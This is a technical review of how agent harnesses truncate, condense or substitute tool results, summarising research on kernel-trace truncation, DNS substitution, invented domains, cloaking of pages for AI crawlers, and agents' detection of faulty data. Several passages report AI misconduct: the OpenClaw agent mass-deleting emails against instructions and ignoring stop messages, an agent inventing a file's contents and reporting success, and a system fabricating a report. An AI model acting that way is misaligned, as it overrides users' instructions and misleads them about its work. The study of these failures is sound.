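Sehgal and colleagues found this kind of cut in the harness of their fault-finding agent, which reads records of activity in the core of a Linux system, called kernel traces. In 720 runs, the harness cut 3,827 of the 11,189 tool results (34%), and every cut left broken JSON.

The model had plenty of room for the missing text. The largest prompt was 23,000 tokens, or only 5.75% of the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. Monitoring only how full the window was would not have revealed the problem.

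The results included two lists of containers, which are isolated packages of software that share a machine. The earlier list showed faults that started a new process during the recording. Only the later list showed faults in containers that were already running. The earlier list almost always reached the model, but the later one reached it in only 4.7% of the 742 calls with shortened results.

The agent's accuracy followed the same pattern. In tests on two applications, it correctly diagnosed 40 to 55 of 60 faults that started a new process, but only 0 to 24 of 60 faults in containers that were already running.

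To check how the loss happened, the researchers took 864 recorded results from 31 runs and shortened them again with two methods. Cutting at a fixed length broke every result that exceeded the limit, while cutting by whole records broke none. The broken results made up only 2.5% of the total, against 34% in the 720 runs. The losses were concentrated in tools that return lists, so a spot check of a few typical calls would probably miss the fault. Half of the results from calls that listed processes broke, compared with 1% from calls that returned short summaries.

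The loss was worst in a recording from a real system with 21 containers, one of which had too little processor time. The list of containers was 33,370 characters long, but the harness allowed only 6,000. The model received 30 of the 118 records in the early list and none of the 128 records in the late one. The faulty container was already running when the recording began, so the cut removed every record in the list that would have shown it.

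### When the agent finds the answer anyway

It would be natural to conclude that the cut caused the wrong answers. Sehgal and colleagues tested this by repairing their harness and then putting back one defect at a time, while keeping the model, tools and task the same. They used five recordings in which a newly started process caused the fault, and ran each one three times. The table gives the median per run:

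| Harness | Correct answers | Tool calls | Results cut | Computations | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired, cuts by whole records | 14 of 15 | 53 | 0 | 18 | 567,000 |
| Cuts at a fixed length | 15 of 15 | 68 | 27 | 32 | 5% more |
| Cuts at a fixed length, keys in reverse order | 15 of 15 | 76 | 30 | 36 | 14% more |
| No cuts, keys in reverse order | 10 of 10 | 48 | 0 | 16 | 12% fewer |

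The cut did not reduce accuracy. The difference between 14 and 15 is a single run and could easily be chance. But the agent made 28% more tool calls when the harness cut at a fixed length, and 43% more when the keys were also in reverse order. The number of computations roughly doubled without producing more findings. Reversing the keys without cutting anything had no such effect.

The researchers had expected accuracy to fall when they reversed the keys, because the cut would then delete the list that named the culprit. The culprit disappeared from every list of containers, but the agent still identified it in all 15 runs. The culprit was the busiest process in the recording, responsible for 14% of all kernel events, so it appeared at the top of the sorted tables the agent computed, and the cut doesn't remove the top of a table.

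The researchers conclude from this that truncation leads to wrong answers only if the agent has no other way to find the right one, and that it causes extra work before it causes errors. A busy process leaves evidence in many places, so losing one list matters little. If the only sign of a noteworthy process is in one field near the end of the output, the agent has no other way to notice it once that field is cut.

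In the 21-container system, for example, the faulty container was one of five similar containers, each responsible for about 1.4% of kernel events. The repaired agent identified it in 3 of 6 runs, while the agent with the fixed-length cut did not identify it in any of its 5 runs.

This fits the rule, but the sample is very small. Even if the cut made no difference, there would be a 12% chance that all three correct answers came from the six repaired runs. All 11 runs also used the same recording, and the three repaired runs that failed did so for reasons unrelated to missing data.

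The larger difference in the original 720 runs is also inconclusive, because faults in containers that are already running may be harder to find in kernel traces. The researchers added two new analysis tools when they repaired the harness, so any later improvement could have come from those tools. They had tried three times before the production test to show a loss of accuracy, but had no repaired agent that worked well enough for a comparison.

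To settle the question, Sehgal and colleagues plan to use an inconspicuous culprit that the repaired agent is known to find, and to vary only how the harness delivers the results. Strict scoring will matter, because an early scorer in the controlled experiment counted any mention of the culprit as correct and gave one version of the harness 14 of 15. When the agent had to name the culprit as its answer, that version scored 2 of 15.

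Results can also be lost when one model passes them to another. The researchers' agent divides an investigation among several workers, each with its own limit on tool calls. In a set of runs with 554 workers, 51% stopped exactly at the limit, and 98 passed on nothing. Without a label, the model that writes the final answer can't distinguish a worker that ran out of calls from one that searched thoroughly and found nothing.

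Claude Code handles this case better. According to Anthropic, it marks a worker's result as partial when the worker reaches its turn limit, and Claude can resume the worker.

### Limits in current software

Sehgal and colleagues also examined current releases of seven agent frameworks, which developers use to build harnesses. Two cut tool results by position, with langchain-core keeping the first 500 characters and smolagents removing the middle of any result longer than 20,000 characters. Three do not shorten results at all, so long results can fill the context window. One shortens only its own records of a run. The researchers found only one component that takes the structure of the text into account. It handles shell commands, cuts by whole lines and includes a notice that it has done so.

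Coding agents have their own output limits. Anthropic's *Claude Code settings* lists a maximum length for shell command output, above which Claude Code removes the middle. For hooks, which are scripts that users attach to certain events, Claude Code instead saves long output to disk and gives the model a preview and the file's location, according to Anthropic's release notes.

In a sample configuration from OpenAI for its coding agent Codex, the agent stores up to 12,000 tokens of each tool result and condenses the conversation when it reaches 64,000 tokens, half of the sample's context window. If the user doesn't set a threshold for condensing, Codex uses the model's default, according to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*.

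| Software | Limit | What happens to longer output |
|---|---|---|
| langchain-core 1.6.12 | 500 characters | Only the beginning remains |
| smolagents 1.26.0 | 20,000 characters | The middle disappears |
| Claude Code, shell commands | Set by the user | The middle disappears |
| Claude Code, hooks | 50K | A file holds the output, and the model sees a preview |
| Codex, sample configuration | 12,000 tokens | Codex stores only this much |

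Removing the middle of tool output works well for program logs, because the error that stopped a program is often near the end. It is riskier for lists, because a model given only the first and last rows of a recall list may treat them as the whole list unless a clear note marks the gap.

### Reports saved to a file

Saving a long result to a file preserves all of it, but the agent then has to open the file. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do so. They gave agents PHREEQC, a program that simulates chemical reactions in water, and 158 multiple-choice questions that required it. PHREEQC's reports can be more than 800,000 characters long.

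In the first version of the test, the model received the report directly, but the harness removed the middle of reports longer than 100,000 characters. In the second, the model received a table of contents and could read any part of the report from a file.

With the table of contents, accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and by 7.9 points for GPT-5.2, although the second drop was not statistically significant. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 showed no detectable change.

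PHREEQC always produces the same output from the same input, so the researchers could rerun all 11,007 simulations and find where each answer went wrong. For each numerical question they checked three things:

- Did the agent compute the correct value?
- If so, did it see that value?
- If it saw the value, did it choose the matching answer?

GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 computed the correct value about equally often with either form of delivery. But with the table of contents, the three GPT models never opened the report in 42% to 60% of runs, compared with about 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the models skipped the report, they usually read a second output file that they had asked the simulator to write.

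In one question about acidity, the report gave a pH of 2.751 and the agent's own file gave 2.75065. GPT-5.1 read only its own file, dropped the last two digits instead of rounding, and chose 2.750, a wrong option.

To rule out differences in the simulations, the researchers paused 131 runs of GPT-5.2 just after a successful simulation. They then continued each run three times with the report given directly to the model and three times with the table of contents instead. Accuracy was 71.2% with the report and 61.8% with the table of contents, a difference of 9.4 points.

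Telling the agents to round correctly did not help. When the researchers instead told them that the report was authoritative and that they should copy its value exactly, the agents skipped it in fewer than 2% of runs, and when they saw the correct value, they chose the right answer about 99% of the time. Delivering the report directly whenever it fit within 100,000 characters also removed most of the problem.

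Accuracy alone can hide this behaviour. GPT-5.4 skipped the report in about 42% of runs, but its overall accuracy did not fall because it also computed the correct value more often when it had the table of contents. With the instruction to use the report, its accuracy rose by about eight points.

In the kernel-trace experiment, a second route still led to the right answer after the harness had deleted the evidence. In the simulator study, a second route led some agents to the wrong answer even though the full report was still available. Zhang and colleagues point out that the loss depended on questions that needed the report's full precision. It would probably be smaller in tasks where a difference in the third decimal place doesn't matter.

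### Condensing the conversation

Even if every tool result is short, a long conversation eventually fills the context window. The harness then has to end the run or condense what came before. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, compared three techniques, alone and in combination:

- Elision replaces the content of an old tool result with a short placeholder.
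- Recall saves the original content outside the conversation, so that the agent can ask for it again.
- Summarisation has the model write a summary of older messages, which then replaces them.

In the full combination, the harness saves long tool results and replaces them with placeholders when the conversation passes a first threshold. If the conversation still exceeds a second, higher threshold, the harness summarises the oldest messages. It always keeps the system prompt, the original task and the most recent turns word for word.

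The researchers tested four models on two sets of programming tasks, with context windows of 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. Condensing lost some detail, but it helped most when the window was small, mainly because it prevented runs from ending early when the window overflowed. Agents rarely used recall, and it made them no more accurate than placeholders alone.

A coding agent can often recover deleted details by opening the same file again, so this finding doesn't necessarily mean that the details seldom matter. *When the harness decides success* (2026) points out that the study by Fan and colleagues does not separate information that an agent can look up again from information that it can't. If a summary omits a conclusion that the agent reached an hour ago, that conclusion may not be in any file.

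A user's instruction can also exist only in the conversation. In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta AI, reported that she had nearly lost control of her email inbox to an agent called OpenClaw. In posts quoted by Willison (2026), she said she had asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete, and to take no action until she told it to.

This had worked on a small test inbox. Yue's real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which condenses the conversation. She wrote that during compaction the agent "lost my original instruction". It began deleting emails in bulk and continued after she sent three messages telling it to stop. According to AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue*, she reportedly had to shut it down from the computer it was running on.

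Yue's own explanation accounts for why the agent started deleting emails without permission, but not why it continued after her later messages. Those were only minutes old, and a harness that condenses a conversation would normally keep the latest messages. The test inbox could not have revealed the problem because it was too small to trigger condensing.

Fan and colleagues' harness keeps the original task word for word, but this protects only instructions that are part of that task. Yue's message began with "Check this inbox too", which suggests that she sent it during an existing conversation. A harness can protect a restriction given mid-conversation more reliably by enforcing it outside the conversation, for example by blocking every deletion until the user approves it.

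## Substituted data: DNS changes, redirects and pages served in place of the source

An agent requests data by name, usually a web address, and treats whatever comes back as the data it requested. Substitution happens when the wrong server answers, or when the right server sends a different document. For example, a request for a retailer's recall list can reach a test server, or reach the right server and return a login page.

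Substitution can be benign, administrative or hostile:

- In benign substitution, nobody meant to replace the data. An engineer forgets to update an address after a move, and requests keep going to the old server.
- In administrative substitution, someone replaces the data on purpose but not to deceive. A company's web filter shows a warning in place of a blocked site.
- In hostile substitution, someone wants the reader to take false data for the real thing. An attacker copies a bank's website and sends the bank's customers to the copy.

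When an administrator replaces a page such as a recall list with a warning, the substitution is often easy to recognise because the two look nothing alike. Attackers' pages are harder to recognise because they imitate the original. A test server can look just as convincing because it usually runs the same software as the real one.

### How a DNS lookup can lead to another server

To find the server behind a domain name, the computer that runs the harness goes through several steps:

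1. It looks in a local file of fixed addresses and in its own cache.
2. If it finds nothing, it asks a resolver, a server that looks up names for other computers. An internet provider, an employer or a public DNS service usually runs the resolver.
3. If the resolver has no stored answer, it asks a root server, which refers it to the servers for the ending of the name, such as ".com".
4. Those servers refer the resolver to the domain's own name servers, which hold the records that the domain's owner has set.
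5. The name servers return a numerical address, or an alias that points to another name. The resolver looks up that other name in the same way.
6. The resolver stores the address and passes it back, and the harness connects to it.

According to Akamai, a company that delivers and protects websites, all this usually takes milliseconds. The agent sees none of it.

If a domain name does not exist, the resolver should report that, and the tool call fails with an explicit error. Some internet providers' resolvers return the address of a server that shows adverts or search suggestions. An agent that gets a domain name slightly wrong may then receive a page with status 200 instead of an error.

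When a computer looks up a blocked name, a filtering resolver may report that the name does not exist or return the address of a server with a warning page. If the name belongs to a malicious site, the resolver may return the address of a sinkhole, a server that security teams use to catch such traffic. The agent sees a short notice, an empty page or a failed connection.

Hotels and airports often block internet access until the user logs in or accepts their terms. Until then, the network may answer every DNS lookup with the address of its login portal, so an agent on a connected laptop gets the login page for every unencrypted site it requests. On encrypted connections, advert servers, filters and portals usually cause a certificate error instead, because they can't prove that they own the requested domain.

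Many companies answer DNS lookups differently inside and outside their own network, so that staff can reach internal servers under familiar names. An agent running on an engineer's laptop may therefore read a different database than it would in the cloud, even though the address is the same and the page looks normal in both places.

An abandoned DNS record can let someone else control what a domain name serves. For example, the retailer might point an alias at a server it rents from a cloud provider, then end the rental but leave the alias in place. If the provider lets another customer claim the old server's name, that customer controls what the agent and other visitors receive under the retailer's domain name. Akamai warns that attackers can use records left over from retired AI services to impersonate those services. It also says automated scanners already look for abandoned records, though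 it sells protection against this and may have an interest in stressing the danger.

An attacker can also break into the owner's domain management account and change the DNS records directly. Resolvers then pick up the false address as their stored answers expire. In April 2026, attackers changed the DNS records of CoW Swap, a cryptocurrency trading service, to send its visitors to a phishing site. The first public warning came about 47 minutes later. An agent that read prices from the site during that time would have received whatever the attackers chose to display.

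Attackers don't always need the owner's account. Palo Alto Networks' *What Is DNS Hijacking?* lists attacks on the user's computer, the router and queries in transit, as well as attacks through a rogue DNS server. When an attacker forges answers in transit, the domain's records stay the same, so an owner who checks them will find nothing wrong. Signed DNS records can expose a forged answer, but not a false record that an attacker entered through the owner's account.

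### When the test server answers

There seems to be no well-documented public case in which a DNS fault led an AI agent to a wrong answer. *AI Security Test Targeted Real Companies After a Naming Error* (Freestone, 2026) describes a related case, in which models attacked a real company because of a wrong name. The lack of reported DNS cases is weak evidence that such errors don't happen, since people could not detect them from a log of requested addresses.

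Such a fault could go unnoticed with the recall list. Suppose the retailer's engineers keep a test server with 10,000 rows, and the list's domain name resolves to that server inside the company network. The agent runs in the cloud for months and correctly reports 1,200 recalls. Then the retailer moves the agent to an office machine, and the same request returns 300 recalls.

Nothing in the tool result reveals the change. Fetching the list again doesn't help, because the same lookup leads to the same server.

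The damage is greater if customers ask about individual products. Suppose the test data marks 300 products at random. Since 12% of all products are really under recall, about 36 of those 300 will be right by chance:

| | Really under recall | Not under recall |
|---|---|---|
| Marked as recalled on the test server | 36 | 264 |
| Not marked on the test server | 1,164 | 8,536 |

The agent misses 97% of the real recalls and reports 264 recalls that don't exist, but it is right about 8,572 of the 10,000 products, or 86%. If an engineer tests it on ten random products, there is a 21% chance that all ten answers are correct. Ten products the engineer knows are under recall would make a much better test, because the agent would probably get every one wrong.

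Every recall in the truncated list was real, but with the test server's list, the agent can't trust the recalls it finds either.

### Domains that models invent

DNS can work correctly and still lead an agent to the wrong party if the agent looks up the wrong name. Models sometimes produce plausible web addresses that don't exist. Anyone can register an unused domain, set up a server and obtain a valid certificate for it.

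Unit 42's *Phantom Squatting*, published in June 2026 by the threat research team of Palo Alto Networks, measured how often models invent such addresses. The researchers used 685,339 prompts about 913 brands, which asked for things like the billing portal of a postal service's online marketplace. Two small, inexpensive models from 2025 answered them at three levels of randomness and produced 2.1 million different addresses:

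| Result | Addresses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| DNS has no such name | 809,455 | 37% |
| High risk, such as a parked domain | 41,313 | 1.9% |
| Already flagged as malicious | 13,229 | 0.6% |

The prompts deliberately exploited known weaknesses, such as the tendency of models to accept a false premise, so these error rates don't represent ordinary use. The share of addresses that did not exist was 44.6% for one model and 27.5% for the other. Even the least random setting gave a rate of 35%.

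Unit 42 counts about 250,000 unregistered domains among these addresses, but it classifies only 10.8% of the non-existent addresses, about 87,600, as entirely invented domains. Because 87,600 addresses can't contain 250,000 different domains, the figures are consistent only if many addresses in other categories, such as invented subdomains, also belong to unregistered domains.

The researchers monitored the unregistered domains to see whether anyone would register them. On 8 March 2026 the models produced 13 addresses on a domain that resembled the postal marketplace's own. Someone registered that domain 23 days later and set up a phishing site. Another domain, which the models had produced in February, became a fake postal service site 51 days later and offered a malicious Android app.

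Unit 42 concludes that attackers and models arrive at these names in the same way. Its main evidence is that the attacker in the marketplace case used an AI coding assistant, which left a project folder on the server. This shows the attacker wrote the site's code with AI, but not that a model suggested the domain. Criminals can easily think of a bank's name followed by "business" themselves, and one attacker registered such a name 11 months before Unit 42's models produced it. A watch list of 250,000 plausible names would also contain some that criminals register anyway.

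The phishing sites in these cases targeted people. Unit 42 argues that agents face a greater risk because they can fetch a page and act on it without a human decision, but it describes no case in which an agent did so. Reputation filters offer little protection against a new domain, which has no history. An agent can avoid much of the risk by taking addresses from a maintained list instead of generating them.

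### Login pages, error pages and bot challenges

Even if the name and the server are right, the server can send a different document. It may reply with a redirect, which gives another address to load, and many tools follow redirects automatically. When a login session has expired, a website often redirects to its login page, which loads normally with status 200. An agent that asked for a customer's orders then receives the login form instead. If it looks only for order numbers, it may conclude that the customer has no orders.

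When a server redirects a request to a login page, the agent doesn't receive a 401, the status code for missing or invalid login details. In the tests in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, agents that received a 401 reported the failure in 53.4% of runs and seldom invented an answer.

Missing pages cause a similar problem. A server should return status 404 for a page that doesn't exist, but some servers send a "page not found" message with status 200, which engineers call a soft 404. *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (2026) cites earlier research in which about 29% of the dead links in a sample were soft 404s. One way to detect a soft 404 is to request a random address next to the real one and compare the responses. If they match, the real page is probably missing too. According to the paper, this method can't catch parked domains, which show a placeholder where a website used to be.

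Websites also try to keep automated visitors out, sometimes with a challenge, such as a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* used an automatic classifier to sort 4,560 responses with status 200. The classifier labelled about 5% of them as either challenges (159) or blocks (83), such as a notice that the visitor's location is not supported. The sample included test requests as well as ordinary pages, so an agent's rate could be higher or lower.

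Most studies of blocking miss these pages because they count only explicit errors. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) tested 10,000 websites with four browser configurations. When the Chromium browser ran without a visible window, 1,521 sites returned an error status that suggested a block, compared with 677 to 721 for each of the other three configurations. An agent can thus lose access to hundreds of sites when someone changes how its browser runs.

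Blocking also depends on which page the agent visits. Sakib, Akram and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Landing Page*, sent crawlers to 2,000 popular websites. Sites refused standard browser automation more often after the first page, but a version designed to avoid detection largely prevented this increase. Testing an agent only on home pages would therefore underestimate how often sites block it. The researchers counted only two error codes as refusals, so their figures exclude blocks sent with status 200.

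### An error message that became a news story

An error message can also take the place of data inside the agent's own software. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, describes a personal assistant system that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends the results to its owner through messaging apps. One nightly job used a model to look for connections across about 290 notes. It went wrong in five steps:

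1. A malformed character in collected text interrupted the job while it was writing a request to the model, so the request was incomplete.
2. The adapter, the program that passes requests to the models, rejected it with the message "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
3. The job wrote its log messages to the same channel as its results, so it saved the error message in a cache as if it were a finding from the notes.
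4. A second model request asked for connections between the findings. The model read the error messages and wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", although no such crisis appeared in the notes. Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models.
5. The system sent the analysis to the owner as a routine digest.

The substitute text came from the system's own adapter, not from a website, and no attacker was involved. The most important repair was a three-character code change that sent log messages to a separate channel.

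Wu documented 22 silent failures in this system over eight weeks and sorted them by how they escaped notice:

| Type | What happens | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Platform quirks | The code works on the test computer but not on the live one | 1, plus 6 smaller events |
| Wrong design assumptions | The code expects a file location or format that differs in practice | 4 |
| Swallowed errors | The software drops an error or removes its cause | 5 |
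| Fabrication | The system turns errors or unlabelled text into a plausible false report | 4 |
| Skipped steps and blind diagnostics | Someone forgets a set-up step, or a diagnostic tool lacks access and finds nothing | 8 |

In another fabrication, the system saved one of its own alerts in the chat history as an ordinary message. When the owner asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model treated the alert as a task and told him to change his computer's security settings.

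The longest failure, a broken backup, lasted 60 days. The operating system was denying access to both the backup job and the tools Wu used to investigate it. The tools returned empty output, which the system recorded as normal. An agent makes the same mistake if it takes a blocked page as proof that there is nothing to find.

*Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) cites Wu for the claim that a person reading the output "first caught" 70% of the system's silent failures. Wu makes the slightly weaker claim that people "ultimately" caught roughly 70%, and describes the shares as qualitative. The system's 4,286 automated tests caught almost none, partly because of how Wu chose the incidents, since a failure that the tests had caught would not have been silent. The incidents also exclude failures that nobody had noticed by the end of the study.

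The figure comes from one system with an unusually attentive owner, and no independent reviewer checked the classification. Claude helped build the system, investigate the incidents and draft the paper. The study is better evidence of how such failures happen than of how common they are.

### Pages that only agents receive

A website can also recognise an agent and deliberately send it a different page, a practice known as cloaking. *A Whole New World* (2025) describes three ways to recognise a visitor:

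- The site reads the user agent, a short text in which the client identifies itself.
- The site compares the visitor's network address with lists of known addresses.
- The site checks whether the visitor's software runs scripts, since some crawlers don't.

SPLX's *OpenAI’s new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025) describes test pages that the security company built to show one version to ordinary browsers and another to OpenAI's Atlas, ChatGPT and Perplexity. The company reported that it could reliably change what the AI tools read. Because it used its own pages, the test shows that cloaking works but not how many websites use it.

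The magazine *Time* has converted its web pages into plain text versions for AI systems and sells adverts in them, according to Digiday's *Time has started serving ads to AI agents*. The adverts are questions and answers about a brand, labelled "sponsored content". *Time* and its advertising partner, Mobian, claim to be the first to place adverts specifically for agents.

In *How Time Serves Ads to AI Agents*, Lane (2026) requested the same articles under different user agents. When he identified himself as the Chrome browser, he received the normal page. When he identified himself as a crawler from OpenAI, Anthropic or Perplexity, he received the text version, and about a quarter of these pages contained an advert. Google's and Bing's search crawlers got the same page as people.

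On the pages with adverts, the advert made up 41% to 70% of the text and came before the article. One advert was about 20,000 characters long, or very roughly 5,000 tokens. Many harnesses limit the length of the text they deliver, and one that keeps only the first 5,000 tokens of such a page would deliver the headline, the advert and little or none of the article.

Lane also points out that the "sponsored content" label appears only at the start of the advert. A system that splits the page into pieces and retrieves one from the middle would get the bank's claims under *Time*'s name, without the label. He did not test whether this happens. A user who opens the link to check the agent's source would see the ordinary page, without the advert the agent read.

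Lane first sent his requests with curl, a common command-line program, and the results wrongly suggested that *Time* blocked several of the agents. When he sent the same user agents from a Python program, he received the text pages and adverts. He suspects that the site also examines how a client starts an encrypted connection, and refuses clients whose behaviour doesn't match their stated identity. He now recommends repeating such tests with a second, unrelated program. Even then, the real agent may receive something different, because the tester is only impersonating it.

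Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, avoided this problem by checking what real chatbots repeated. They set up 20 websites that gave each visiting crawler different facts. One crawler might read that a person came from New York, and another that she came from Los Angeles. They then asked 18 chatbots about the sites. If a chatbot consistently repeated the facts given to one crawler, its data had probably come through that crawler.

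The chatbots often repeated facts that only search engines' crawlers had received. Many also visited the sites using ordinary browsers' user agents, and some answers came from stored copies. A chatbot may therefore read the version of a page meant for people, for agents or for a search engine, and the chatbot's name doesn't indicate which one. To reproduce a wrong answer, an investigator has to fetch the page by the same route the chatbot used, but the chatbot's provider may not disclose that route.

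## How often agents notice faulty data unaided

Agents sometimes notice faulty data without help from their harness, for example when a total is impossibly large or two results disagree. Researchers measure how often by deliberately altering a tool result and letting the agent continue. Their figures vary widely, partly because the studies measure different things.

### Four outcomes to measure separately

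An experiment can record whether the agent notices the fault, tells the user about it, changes course and reaches the right result. Suppose the agent has to count the products marked as recalled in the retailer's list, but receives only the first 1,000 of its 10,000 rows, which contain 45 of the 1,200 recalls. Each of the four outcomes can then occur without the other three:

| The only outcome that occurs | Example |
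|---|---|
| Noticing | The agent remarks in its reasoning that 45 recalls seems low, then answers "45" without comment |
| Telling the user | The agent answers "45, but the list may be incomplete", a caveat it adds to every answer |
| Changing course | The agent switches to another tool because the first was slow, gets the same rows and answers "45" |
| Reaching the right result | The agent answers "1,200" because it also read a press release with the total, and never compares the two |

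A right answer doesn't prove that the agent noticed the faulty data. In the kernel-trace study, the agent named the right container as the culprit even though the harness had cut it from every list of containers.

An agent can also work around a fault in a way that hides it. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) set 200 tasks with obstacles such as broken or missing tools. It describes an agent that was supposed to download a file but instead invented the contents, saved them and reported success to the user.

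### Explicit errors and plausible wrong values

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured several of these outcomes in the same trials. It used 24 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a test of how well models use tools. The tasks involve simulated services such as a file system, a trading account and a travel agency, and each typically contains five user requests.

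A program between the agent and its tools introduced at most one fault per trial:

| Fault | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| Timeout | An error message |
| Missing tool | A message that the tool is unavailable |
| Renamed parameter | A message that the tool doesn't recognise an input |
| Corrupted value | A normal-looking result with wrong content, such as a number that is off by 20% to 60% or a list with one item missing |

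Later calls worked normally, so the agent had a chance to recover.

Six models each attempted every task twice with each fault and twice without any, which makes 240 trials per model and 1,440 in total. Two of the models then repeated all their trials with an extra instruction, bringing the total to 1,920. In 226 trials the planned fault never occurred, usually because the agent didn't call the affected tool. Kraishan analysed the other 1,694.

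To measure whether agents noticed faulty data, another model read a tool call, its result and the agent's next message, and labelled whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. The model wasn't told whether the trial contained a fault. Its labels matched Kraishan's in 86% of the 92 trials that both had labelled.

| What the tool returned | Trials | Agent treated the result as a problem |
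|---|---|---|
| An explicit error | 936 | 91.3% |
| A well-formed wrong value | 374 | 58.8% |
| A successful result with no fault | 306 | 26.8% |

The agents reported a problem with well over half of the wrong values, but they also reported one in 26.8% of the trials in which nothing was wrong with the result. They would therefore have raised some of the alarms in the second row even if the values had been correct.

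A simple model gives a rough estimate of how many wrong values they really recognised. Let d be that share, and suppose the agents raise false alarms about the remaining values as often as they do about correct ones. Then

0.588 = d + (1 − d) × 0.268

which gives d = 0.320/0.732, or about 44%. The same calculation gives 88% for explicit errors. The estimate for wrong values is imprecise, because the 95% confidence interval for the 58.8% runs from 46% to 71%.

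The three explicit errors produced almost identical rates, between 91.2% and 91.6%, although each calls for a different response. Kraishan concludes that agents react to the error message more than to the content of a result. To recognise a wrong value, an agent has to compare it with something else, such as a fuel level with the size of the tank. But a share price that is 20% too high can look normal, so some of the wrong values the agents missed were probably impossible for any agent to recognise.

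Kraishan also checked whether each trial left the simulated services in the same state as a fault-free run by the same model. Two fault-free runs matched only 63.3% of the time. The rate was 60.4% after a corrupted value, which is within normal variation, but it fell to 39.9% after a missing tool.

Wrong values can still do harm. If an agent reads a wrong account balance and repeats it to the user, the trial counts as recovered because the account itself hasn't changed.

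Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, found a large gap in recovery too. Their benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks and 270 simulated tools. A fault is either explicit or silent, and either disappears after one call or is permanent. An agent recovers if it retries successfully, finds another route or rightly gives up. With a prompt that warned of tool failures, nine models had these average recovery rates:

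| | Explicit error | Silent fault |
|---|---|---|
| Disappears after one call | 81% | 28% |
| Permanent | 38% | 18% |

Among the six models with published weights, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of about 18 percentage points in task success when there were no faults, but only 5 points in recovery from faults. Six models are too few to establish a general rule.

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 mostly small models and found that explicit errors, such as timeouts, also cut accuracy by about 30%, although a correct retry would have earned full marks.

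### Reasoning models

A reasoning model works through a problem in intermediate steps before it answers or acts, while an instruct model responds directly. One might expect the extra steps to help an agent spot wrong data. Kraishan compared a reasoning and an instruct model from each of three families:

| Model | Treated the fault as a problem | Changed its next action | Matched the fault-free state |
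|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, reasoning | 82.0% | 75.2% | 66.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, instruct | 88.2% | 70.8% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning | 78.6% | 74.6% | 38.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3, instruct | 82.5% | 65.9% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3, reasoning | 67.5% | 92.6% | 44.2% |
| Qwen3, instruct | 84.0% | 74.8% | 46.6% |

Across the three pairs, the reasoning models treated faults as problems 9.3 percentage points less often but changed their next action 10.4 percentage points more often. The small difference in the final state could be due to chance.

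Only the Qwen pair differs clearly on both noticing and acting. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so they never ran. The figures also combine all four faults, and most of the trials involved explicit errors, so the comparison is weak evidence about wrong values in particular. An agent that noticed a fault but wrote nothing about it counted as not noticing, which may have put the reasoning models at a disadvantage.

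### Right answers despite wrong evidence

Agents do much better when they can find the same fact elsewhere. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, a workshop study at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, started from runs in which an agent had answered a HotpotQA question correctly. The researchers replaced one tool result that the answer depended on, then let the agent continue with working tools. They did this in 3,175 runs with three models and six kinds of alteration.

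| Result | Share of judged runs |
|---|---|
| Right answer, and the agent acknowledged the bad evidence | 32.7% |
| Right answer without acknowledgement | 54.8% |
| Wrong answer | 12.5% |

The agents thus reached the right answer in 87.5% of runs, but in more than 60% of those they didn't mention that anything had been wrong. Some may have noticed the contradiction and used the better source. Whether or not an agent noticed, the user doesn't learn that a tool is returning bad data, which matters if the next question depends on that tool alone.

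The success rate was high partly because the agents had already solved every question once. The models may also have known HotpotQA's facts from training. Depending on the condition, GPT-4.1 recovered in 94% to 98% of runs, but Llama-3.3-70B recovered in only 71% to 78%.

The agents often noticed missing or plainly irrelevant evidence, but usually failed to notice wrong evidence that read well. A login page returned in place of a recall list should therefore be easier to catch than a recall list from a test server.

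### From a wrong value to a wrong answer

In *RITE*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on business data that the models were unlikely to know already, using recorded runs of nine e-commerce workflows at a company. In one kind of error, a tool that describes users' interests returns "blockchain" for someone who mainly watches local football, because one video they watched mentioned a blockchain product.

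The experiment had 167 cases. In each one, the agent took over a recorded run at the same point and found the correct value, a plausible wrong value or an explicit error. It could then continue as it liked, and if it repeated the original tool call, it received the correct value.

| Model | Success with the correct value | Success after an explicit error | Success after a wrong value | Noticed the wrong value |
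|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.5% | 50.7% | 40.3% | 33.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 52.6% | 36.3% | 28.0% |
| Range for all ten models | 71.6–82.7% | 50.7–56.4% | 27.7–40.3% | 20.8–33.6% |

Every model did worse after a wrong value than after an explicit error. RITE's rates for noticing are lower than Kraishan's partly because RITE's stricter definition requires an agent to identify the anomaly and act on it.

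Even agents that noticed a wrong value often failed to correct it. In 58% of the runs where they noticed, their latest result from the original tool was still the wrong one. Those that called the tool again completed the task 65.5% of the time, compared with 38.7% for those that didn't.

Across all models, agents called the tool again in only 147 of at most 1,670 runs with a wrong value. The new result was correct in 87 of those 147 runs, and in the other 60 it matched neither the correct value nor the original wrong one. Some agents still failed after obtaining usable data. One recovered the correct timestamps of comments on a live broadcast, but then changed its definition of the opening phase and picked the wrong comment.

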